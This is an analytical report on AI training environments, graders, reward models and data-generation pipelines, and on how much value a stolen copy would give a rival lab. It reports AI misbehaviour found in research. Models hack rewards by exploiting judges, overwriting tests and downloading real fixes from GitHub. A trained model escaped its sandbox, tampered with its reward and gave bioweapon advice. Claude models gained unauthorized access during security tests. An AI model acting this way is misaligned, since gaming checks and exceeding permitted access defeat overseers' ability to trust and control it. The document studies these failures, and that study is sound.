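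The premium for exclusive rights is weak evidence of how large an advantage buyers expect. A vendor that could otherwise sell a suite to four or five labs would need to charge four or five times the price just to break even on a promise not to resell it. Some buyers may also care more about secrecy than about the tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said labs build environments themselves partly to hide what they are training their models to do.

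Estimates of total spending differ widely. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates the company spent on computing power for research and training in 2025. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) put Anthropic's spending far lower, at tens of millions of dollars a year, and projected that it would grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still be less than $500 million. Wing VC is a venture capital firm that has invested in Bespoke Labs, so it had no obvious reason to understate the market. However, its estimate covers only vendors of coding and computer-use environments.

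Vendors' revenue gives a more recent indication. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 summarized in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same six months, according to a securities filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). All model developers together paid Mercor about 6% of what one of them spent on computing. The comparison is rough in both directions because Mercor's revenue includes other data work, such as having experts judge answers, and leaves out every other vendor, while Anthropic's computing bill includes the cost of serving customers.

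The gap seems to be widening. Mercor's revenue in those six months was 70% higher than a year earlier. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that quarterly level, the $1 billion that Anthropic once discussed would be 2.5% of its annual computing bill. The equivalent figure for Chinese labs is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays an estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors, but it gives no separate number for environments.

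Environments can be essential even though they take up a small share of the budget. Because that share is small, cost alone would not stop a leading lab from obtaining an equivalent of a rival's suite, so stealing the suite would mainly save time. A company with less money, or one that American vendors refused to supply, would have more to gain from stealing it.

### Many sellers, fewer good environments

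The argument for guarding training material assumes that it is scarce, which it is not if anyone can buy an equivalent. Anthropic's buying pushes the market in that direction. Kourabi and Patel say that the company is often the first customer of new vendors, sometimes advises them on how to build environments, and makes most of them use particular sandbox frameworks. Shared frameworks make it easier to replace one vendor's product with another's. Investors help pay for the competition by funding startups that typically have only one to three customers. OpenAI buys from fewer vendors and is building its own team of contractors, which would save it the vendors' margins.

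Labs can also get many environments and tasks for free. Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, an open collection, and pays bounties for contributions, which include well-known benchmarks, AI research problems and tasks drawn from textbooks. Mercor released all 33 of its worlds, with the files, prompts, criteria and correct answers, along with the software that runs them.

Labs increasingly automate the work as well. Pipelines already turn public code into thousands of tasks, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which documents a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a similar pipeline for office work. One AI agent plans a workspace, including its tools, files and databases, and searches the web for real information to make the plan plausible. Other agents then write the files in parallel. Another explores the workspace and invents tasks for it, starting from a list of common professional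 jobs. To test the grading, the developers write false solutions that look correct and check for unwanted changes to unrelated files. They produced thousands of environments this way, which counts against Dagher's view that Chinese companies cannot easily make their own training material. However, this does not show how these environments compare with ones that took professionals a week to build.

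Environments vary in quality, which is the main argument against the view that they are becoming a commodity. A researcher at a lab told Barber and Denain that copies of websites have their uses, but that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that people let an AI model write it and barely check the result. The researcher said that this has produced a large number of useless environments. A count of vendors or environments therefore overstates the supply of useful environments. The low prices of simple copies are also a poor guide to the price of a suite that has passed careful checks, especially if the buyer will spend thousands of dollars on computing power for each task.

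The interviewees named maintaining quality at scale as the main bottleneck. One founder said the only limit on the company's revenue was how quickly it could produce more tasks of the required standard. A researcher at one of the newer labs said that contractors need motivation, that some may secretly have a language model do their work, and that someone has to confirm that each task was properly checked. Vendors have a commercial reason to stress these difficulties, because quality control is part of what they charge for, but the researcher was on the buying side and had no such reason.

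### The suite or the organization behind it

An environment's software stays useful longer than its tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, labs buy a website copy once and reuse it for later models. Labs drop tasks as their models master them. A rival that copied a suite would get useful software and a stock of tasks, but would have to find new tasks elsewhere. Wing VC expects the market to go to "environment factories", companies that can keep assembling new environments and refreshing old ones, and it invests in such companies.

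One founder told Barber and Denain in an interview that the main thing established data companies offer is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire for it. Good task writers need knowledge of a profession, a feel for what people want from software and long experience of what current models get wrong. An organization has to find such people and keep their standards up.

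Investors seem to agree. Although Mercor has given away a complete set of worlds, it raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. The announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), describes the company's advantage as its network of experts, evaluation methods and post-training infrastructure, which it uses for both labs and other businesses. In July it had also bought Deeptune, which builds environments. Buying a whole company makes most sense if its team can make more environments, but *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Foody had already invested in Deeptune personally, so the deal is weak evidence.

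Mercor's finances suggest that the organization, too, is only moderately hard to replace. It passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors, and its gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 27% in 2025. An irreplaceable company could normally charge much more than its costs. Much of the value may lie in the experts' time, which a competitor can also buy. Mercor forecasts a 56% margin by 2030, which would indicate a stronger position if it came true.

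In some cases the files themselves are hard to replace. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired defunct startups just to turn their private code into coding environments. The pharmaceutical records behind Hua and Lian's simulated company are also hard to replace, because contractors could not have produced a real firm's history. Makers of business software, some of which now work with labs, know how their products behave in unusual cases that an outsider would miss. A suite that draws on such private material could remain scarce however many vendors there are.

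## Graders and reward models

A task suite's graders limit its quality. Even a realistic simulated company will teach a model to invent figures if its grader accepts them. The value of a copied grader depends on how reliable it is, how hard it would be to replace, and whether it still works for training a different model.

### Programs, judges and reward models

The simplest grader is a program that checks the result. In mathematics, it extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. In coding, it runs tests, as with the calendar bug. Such a program takes little compute and gives identical work the same grade, but someone must be able to define success in code.

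Developers have a language model judge work such as a legal memo or a travel plan against a rubric, a list of criteria. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese news report on data vendors, gives the example of sending an email. A record that the email was sent is not enough, because the model being graded may have written to the wrong person or left out the attachment. Experts break some tasks into 40 or 50 criteria, and a few into more than 100, which raises the price.

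To build a reward model, a developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, has people or another model mark the better one in each pair, and trains a model to predict those choices. The standard this model learns is stored in its weights rather than in written criteria, so nobody can read it.

Any of these graders can reject good work or accept bad work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading answers to the same problems rejected 16.2% of the correct ones and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Programs that match answers tend to be too strict, since they may not recognize that 0.5 equals 1/2. Software tests are often too lax. An automated attacker found incorrect repairs that passed the tests for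 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also be too strict, even after careful checking. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

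In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail of the original programmer's solution. For example, one task is to change the code-checking program pylint so that it reads Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one code change in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two.

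OpenAI audited only 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found faults in about 82 tasks, which is at least 16% of the full 500.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests that let incomplete repairs pass.

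Both are benchmarks, but developers make training tasks from the same sort of code changes. In training, an overly strict test wastes computing power if every attempt fails. It can also reinforce remembering a project's history over fixing its bugs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning showed that it recalled the project's release notes. An audit therefore gives a lab an asset beyond the tests themselves, because the lab then knows which tasks to leave out.

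### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Reward models usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b, and σ converts the difference r(a) − r(b) into the probability that people would prefer a, which is 50% when the scores are equal. Suppose a reward model gives one reply to a customer a score of 2.0 and another a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people would prefer the first reply about 82% of the time.

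During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply the person chose. If the person chose the first reply, the penalty is 0.20. If the person chose the second, it is 1.70, and the trainer adjusts the weights to narrow or reverse the gap.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the result. A score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself, and scores from two reward models are not comparable. This is not a problem for GRPO, which also uses only relative scores.

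### Why a higher score can mean worse work

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer optimizes a language model hard against one. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how both models scored its answers. The gold model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score continued to rise.

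They tested reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. To take made-up values, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At the best of about 22,000, d is 3 and the gain is down to 0.75. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with β log d in place of βd.

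Random error explains only part of this. If the proxy's score is true quality plus random noise, and the two vary equally, answers with very high scores owe half of their advantage to quality and half to luck. The real gain is then half of what the score suggests, but still a gain. Quality falls only if the proxy's errors behave differently in the answers that optimization reaches. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, a reward model may learn to favour length. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in those pairs, and the extra length makes them worse.

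More preference data delays the decline, but with steeply diminishing returns. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no benefit and may do harm. In its simplest form, the rule implies that increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. A rival with a tenth of a lab's preference data would therefore not be far behind, at least for the kinds of prompt the data covers.

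Training against a judge with a rubric can also raise the judge's score while the model gets worse. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical tasks reached a true score of 31.2%, measured on an outside medical test, at about step 240. By step 600 its true score had fallen, although the score from the judge used in training had risen to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

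### Reward hacking and the work of preventing it

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that on coding tasks, a model may search for a published solution or look up later versions of the project, which contain the fix. Other hacks exploit the grader directly. Gupta and Joshi report that some language-model judges approve an answer consisting of a single colon. In one training run, 94% of the model's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to accept answers that opened that way. Models can also exploit subtler biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, noise and biases, such as a bias toward long or flattering answers. Training can raise the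 score by exploiting these biases without improving quality.

This danger depends more on whether the model can find an error and repeat it than on the grader's overall error rate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. The model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards, though a different model collapsed when 30% were wrong. In another experiment, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model learned to write "python", and only 0.6% of its answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

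Developers could easily miss a fault like that if they checked the grader only on a sample of ordinary answers to arithmetic problems, which rarely mention Python. They have to attack the grader or train a model against it, see what the model does, repair the fault and try again. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations".

Repairs can also fail. Gupta and Joshi describe retraining a judge on the phrases that had fooled it. The retrained judge accepted far fewer wrong answers during training, but a new search found phrases that still fooled retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. When language models wrote replacement tests for faulty coding tasks, 62% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the known correct solution. However, a procedure that checked each repair by running it fixed 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60.

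A grader that is good enough now may not remain so. One model that checked answers without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because the strong model's mistakes were more convincing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cites earlier findings that fixed rubrics become outdated as the model in training changes.

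The work of repairing graders is the best reason to think that good ones are scarce. Anyone who copies a finished grader benefits from every past repair without having to repeat the work, but the copy stops improving unless the new holder can continue the repairs.

### Gains that owe little to the grader

A model may improve during training for reasons unrelated to the quality of its grader. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), as summarized by Gupta and Joshi, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Chinese mathematics model, gained 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 test when trained with random rewards. With correct rewards it gained 29.1 points, only 7.7 more.

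The result did not carry over to the Llama and OLMo2 models, which improved little or got worse, and it mostly disappeared on a newer mathematics contest. The researchers attributed the gain to clipping, a feature of the training method that limits the size of each update. They think clipping strengthened the model's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to work well. Critics suspect that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

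Contamination may not be the full explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are, and its researchers believe that their training data did not overlap with Qwen's. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards had sharply different effects on an OLMo-2 model depending on whether meaningless prompts came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. This suggests that a prompt can draw out an ability the model already has, and that random updates sometimes reinforce it.

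This unresolved disagreement affects how much weight to give any claim that a grader or task suite improved a model. A convincing experiment would also train the same model with a random grader for comparison. The disagreement also limits the evidence on graders in general, because 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a model from the Qwen family.

### Using a copied grader on a different model

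Test programs and answer keys are highly portable because they check only the result, regardless of which model produced it. But they are of little use without the matching tasks, so a thief would need the rest of the suite. Rubrics are also portable, since they are text that any capable model can apply.

Reward models are less portable. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with each of 17 reward models. Some of the reward models also came from the Tulu line, and others came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's post-trained version of the same base model. The table leaves out three reward models that the team deliberately made bad.

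| Reward model built from | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Trained model's average score (54.1 before) | Average score when picking the best of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, with preference data that matched the training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu, with other preference data | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

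The reward models from Llama Instruct were the most accurate, but they improved the trained model by at most 2.3 points, while the matched Tulu reward models improved it by at least 5.4. One possible reason is that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model, as Malik and colleagues found in a separate test. The experiment used only reward models that split text into tokens in the same way as Tulu, all of which descend from Llama 3.1 8B. If a different post-training history is enough to lose most of the benefit, a reward model from a different family might well do no better, but the experiment did not test this.

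In the last column, however, where the reward models only picked the best of 16 finished answers, the reward models from Llama Instruct did best. *MASPRM* (2025) found a similar result across model families. Its reward model, which scores intermediate steps, was trained on the work of Qwen agents. When it guided Llama agents in a search for solutions, they beat a search without a reward model by 8.7 to 13.0 points. A stolen reward model could thus be useful for picking good examples for fine-tuning, even if it failed in reinforcement learning.

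Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe for a good reward model to their own model instead of using the finished reward model. The preference data and training settings would therefore be more useful to a thief than the reward model's weights. Even the recipe may add little, because above a fairly low standard, a better reward model made almost no difference in their experiment. The least accurate of the matched reward models in the table scored 49.8, but the model trained with it scored 60.2, about as good as any other. The experiment involved only small models and general skills.

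### Replacing a reward model with a general one

A developer who cannot get a rival's reward model can use a strong general model as the grader. The simplest way is to give it the task, the answer and the criteria, and use its verdict as the reward. The developer can also have it pick the better answer in each of many pairs, then train a smaller reward model on those choices, which takes less compute to run. Gao's and Aouad's teams both used the second method in their experiments, with a large reward model as the labeller.

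General models were already good at grading in 2025. In most categories of RewardBench 2, a grader must find the one correct answer among four. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5, while the best specialized reward model scored 84.1. In mathematics, Gemini outscored that reward model 89.8 to 77.6. Today's general models are far stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.

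At least one lab appears to have done this with a competitor's model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese lab DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through its outputs. Some requests had Claude grade answers against rubrics, so that it served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers through technical records. The company has an interest in the matter, since the same post argues for export controls. It does not say how many of the more than 150,000 exchanges were for grading. If all of them were, they would have covered about 11 times as many attempts as Surge AI's training run on 1,700 coding tasks.

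Using a general model as the judge has limits. The company that runs the model can close the developer's accounts, although an open-weight model avoids that problem. The judge must also be accurate enough. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the trained model worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. A general model also replaces the judge more easily than it replaces the expert who knows what a good answer contains. Models trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on a medical test, compared with 35.9 for those whose rubrics drew on such answers.

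A lab that trails the leaders can use a stronger model as its grader, so it has little need to steal a reward model. A frontier lab has no stronger model to use and would gain more from a rival's expert-written rubrics, answer keys and well-tested checking programs, especially in fields where its own model cannot tell good work from bad.

### Loopholes that come with the copy

A copied grader comes with any faults its owner hasn't found, and some may matter more to the new holder because whether a model exploits a loophole depends partly on its existing tendencies. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which some Qwen models learned to overwrite the tests that graded them, while a Llama model of similar size hardly did so even after training on examples of cheating. A grader that has worked well for years at one lab could therefore fail quickly at another.

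Models can also pick up reward hacking from the trajectories they are fine-tuned on. In the same experiments, researchers first fine-tuned six models on trajectories of which only 1.2% contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models without this fine-tuning also hacked, but their performance only levelled off. These samples are too small to show that such data makes hacking more common. Removing the trajectories that had earned their reward by hacking stopped models from inheriting the behaviour, but this requires a more reliable grader than the one that passed them.

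Changing the judge does not necessarily help, because different models make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent judgement as two.

### When cheating in training spreads

Training with faulty graders can make a model misbehave more broadly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 real environments it knew to be hackable. The model came to pursue high scores by almost any means. In simulated tests, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

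The experiment was an extreme case, since every environment was faulty. Another language model also simulated the results of every action. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misconduct. But milder versions of the problem had occurred in its normal training. In February 2026, a model in training began leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, including on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

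By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included hackable graders, broken tasks and incorrect settings. Anyone who had copied the collection before then would have received both good and faulty environments, with no list of which were faulty. A careful thief could look for the faults, but Anthropic had missed some, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

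Anthropic again paused some training in the summer, suspending its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. It had resumed most of this training by the end of August. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. The pause was therefore mainly about containing models, although some environments still had to wait for a manual review.

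Reports that Anthropic also paused purchases of training data are much less certain. They come from a pseudonymous social media user who cited unnamed people in the data industry and blamed poor data quality. Neither Anthropic's post nor the Axios report mentions purchases. However, the claim would fit a wider trend. Huxiu reports that AI developers have begun to measure how each batch of data affects their models, and that some have blacklisted vendors after finding their data disorganized.

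## Curated datasets and the pipelines that generate them

A data-generation pipeline is the process that produces a curated dataset, including the developers' judgement about what to keep. Someone who steals the dataset can train on it at once but will eventually exhaust it, whereas stealing the pipeline lets them keep making new data once they pay for the computing power to run it. Coding is the best field for comparing the two because several teams have published both.

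### From 450,000 code changes to 21,336 tasks

SWE-bench's creators set up each project's software by hand, which limited them to a few well-known projects. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the work for Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their pipeline has four main steps:

1. They downloaded about 450,000 code changes linked to reported issues, from more than 30,000 projects whose licences allow reuse.
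2. They kept changes that the project had accepted, that resolved a single issue, that touched no more than 15 files, and that altered both the tests and the rest of the code. About 153,400 remained.
3. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the projects' setup files and wrote up to three recipes for installing the software needed for each task. If a recipe failed, the model read the error log and tried to correct it. It found a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
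4. They ran each task's tests before and after the original fix, as in SWE-bench, and kept the task only if the fix repaired every failing test and broke no others.

The pipeline turned 4.7% of the original changes into tasks, for a total of 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects. The filters in the second step removed two-thirds of the changes, and installing and testing the software removed 86% of the rest. A yield this low does little harm when the raw material is free and plentiful, but a company with only its own code would run out of suitable changes much sooner.

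These checks show that the tests distinguish the original fix from the bug, but not that the issue is clear or the tests are fair. Badertdinov and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model on human reviewers' verdicts from SWE-bench Verified and used it to label every task. On 413 examples held back from training, the model was right about whether the tests were fair 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common verdict. It was right about whether the issue was clear 79% of the time, no better than always giving the more common verdict.

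### Planting bugs in working code

*SWE-smith* gets the current version of a project running before creating any tasks, then introduces many different bugs into it, so one environment supports hundreds of tasks. An AI agent installs the software and runs its tests, and a person spends about eight minutes per project checking the setup. The pipeline then generates bugs in several ways and keeps a bug only if it makes at least one previously passing test fail. A language model uses the bug, a failing test and the test's output to write a report like one a user might file. The original code provides the correct solution to each task.

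| How the pipeline makes a bug | Share of bugs that broke a test | Model cost per attempt | Score of a small model trained on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts an error into a function | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
| A program alters the code by fixed rules | 40.2% | none | 8.6% |
| A model undoes a past change to the project | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |
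| A program combines several of these bugs | 96.9% | none | – |

In the calendar library, a model using the second method would be given only the name and description of the function that adds a month. It would write its own version, which might not account for February being short. A programmer could make a similar mistake. By contrast, a model asked directly to introduce a bug typically changes about three lines.

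The last column shows scores on SWE-bench Verified after training on 507 successful trajectories per method. Inserting an error directly was cheap and usually worked, but the small model scored lowest after training on those tasks. The margins of error are 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the ranking is uncertain, but it suggests that the number of tasks in a dataset is a poor guide to its value.

The collection of 50,137 tasks from 128 projects cost $1,360 and took one researcher about 20 hours. That sum covered bug reports for only about 10,000 of the tasks, and reports for the rest would have added roughly $1,000. With those included, each task would cost about five cents. Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted $200 to $2,000 for a vendor's task, though vendors' tasks often involve longer and more varied work than repairing one function.

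A general model asked to invent bugs tends to repeat familiar ones. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 13,407 real bug fixes in reverse, with the repaired code as the input and the bug as the output. Training needed only one graphics card. When the model generated 200 bugs for each source file, 88% of the usable ones were still distinct.

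A second version of the model describes the bug in words, and another model then writes the code. Four lower-cost coding models solved 17% to 37% of the resulting tasks, compared with 70% to 97% of SWE-bench Verified. Low pass rates can also come from vague bug reports, so they do not prove that the tasks are good for training. The fixes that Chen and colleagues reversed came from public datasets, including SWE-rebench. A finished dataset can thus become the raw material for a new pipeline, which makes it more useful to a thief than its existing tasks alone.

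### Turning attempts into training examples

A second kind of pipeline has a model attempt tasks and keeps the attempts that pass as trajectories for fine-tuning. For *SWE-smith*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks, and 36% passed. *SWE-smith* found that repeated solutions to easy tasks made the trained model worse, so it kept at most three trajectories per task, which left 5,016. Training on these raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%, the best result for an open-weight model at the time. A developer with access to a stronger model can therefore use distillation, or training on that model's outputs, in place of stolen trajectories.

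Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) is a much larger public dataset of the same kind. The company, which sells cloud computing for AI, took 51,201 tasks from three public collections, SWE-smith, SWE-rebench and R2E-Gym. It had Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model, attempt each task four or eight times. This produced 258,134 trajectories, of which 155,144 passed the tests. The attempts cost about $130,000, or 84 cents for each one that passed. Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on the successful trajectories without reinforcement learning, scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Together AI gives the gain over the original model as 23.0%, which could mean percentage points or a relative increase.

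All the trajectories in the dataset come from one harness, most of the tasks are bug fixes, and no user sends messages while the model is working. Together AI warns that a model trained on this data may do worse with other tools or instructions.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, reports that gains from training on one harness's trajectories carried over only weakly to other harnesses. Trajectories from OpenHands, which is specialized for software engineering, helped little when the model worked in another harness, SWE-agent.

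Tasks are more portable than trajectories because a new owner can rerun them in its own harness, though some may fail to run there. CoderForge-Preview, which counted tasks that were valid in its own setup, included only 9,764 of SWE-rebench's 21,336 tasks, although other filters may have removed some of the others.

### The stages behind Qwen3-Coder-Next

The Qwen Team used several pipelines in sequence. It started with SWE-smith, SWE-rebench and two other public collections, planted new bugs in their code, and obtained about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages. It also had an AI agent build environments from real code changes on GitHub.

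The data then went through several stages of training:

- In midtraining, the model read trillions of tokens, mostly code and web pages. They included trajectories that the larger Qwen3-Coder-480B had produced in six harnesses. The team discarded those in which the model failed the task, never signalled that it had finished, or wrote malformed commands.
- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from trajectories that the team had verified by running them, along with other examples.
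- The team next trained specialist models for areas such as web development and software engineering. For reinforcement learning on software engineering, it used different tasks from those used in fine-tuning and removed the ones that were too easy or failed for reasons unrelated to the model.
- Finally, it trained one model on the outputs of all the specialists.

The finished model scored about 71% on SWE-bench Verified in each of three harnesses, although it uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. The report does not separate the effect of the data from the effects of the base model and training methods.

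The team developed much of its judgement by seeing what went wrong. The agent that built environments sometimes wrote checks that tested nothing, so the team filtered these out and trained a dedicated model to build better environments. During reinforcement learning, the coding model learned to reconnect its copy of a project to GitHub and download the real fix. The team then added a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to the project and a word such as "git" or "curl". Someone who stole the 800,000 tasks without this rule could end up training a model that mainly learned to look up answers.

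### Starting reinforcement learning without reasoning traces

The projects above all used successful attempts by an existing model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a model whose developers avoided this. They did not train on the outputs of other companies' models, and they began reinforcement learning with a model that had not been trained on reasoning traces, the parts of trajectories in which a model works through a problem. At first, they instructed the model to think before answering and rewarded correct answers. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro.

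A developer with good tasks, reliable graders and enough computing power can therefore produce its own reasoning traces. Stealing a set would save it only time and computing power. The savings could be large, since Microsoft AI's training took thousands of steps and used up to 128 attempts per problem.

For coding tasks, Microsoft AI built a pipeline that it says was inspired by SWE-rebench. From 102 million code changes, it selected 4.87 million that were linked to issues and passed basic filters. An AI agent built working environments for 2.08 million of them. Of these, 745,452 had tests that distinguished the fixed code from the buggy code, and 265,617 remained after repeated runs in the sandboxes used for training. That is 5.5% of the 4.87 million, whereas about 14% of SWE-rebench's filtered changes became tasks. The lower yield may reflect stricter checks, since Microsoft AI also discarded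 tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results across runs.

Another agent then read each task's description, code and tests, scored the task for clarity and fairness, and rewrote poor descriptions. SWE-rebench's automatic labels did badly at this step. Microsoft AI also reused environments that worked but had failed its quality checks, creating new tasks in them with methods similar to SWE-smith's.

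The pipeline kept filtering problems during training. For each problem, the model first made 16 attempts. If between 5% and 80% of them succeeded, it made the full 128, and the trainer used the problem only if the final pass rate was between 10% and 80%. As the model improved, some problems became too easy and dropped out, while others that had been too hard became usable. A thief would therefore want the full collection, not just the problems in use at one point in training.

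Trajectories can be reused after the model that produced them is replaced. When a training run collapsed or a better base model became available, Microsoft AI fine-tuned the new starting model on about a million reasoning traces from the previous run and continued training from there. Traces from very early in training noticeably lowered performance, so old trajectories lose value as the model improves.

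Including traces that ended in wrong answers worked about as well as using only correct ones, though the developers give no figures for the comparison. They had more than enough correct traces and used only those. The result may not hold for long coding tasks. If it does, a thief could make good use of trajectories even without the graders that sorted them.

### Records that no pipeline can generate

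All these pipelines need source data. Public code comes with bug reports, fixes and tests, but most office work leaves no public record. A pipeline can generate synthetic company email, as Xiaomi's does, but that email doesn't show how people at a real company dealt with an unexpected problem.

Product usage logs can fill part of this gap. Together AI points out that users often correct or redirect coding agents, and that open datasets lack these exchanges. A company with a popular coding product collects them every day. Its logs also show which requests are common and where the agent tends to fail, which can help the company choose new tasks.

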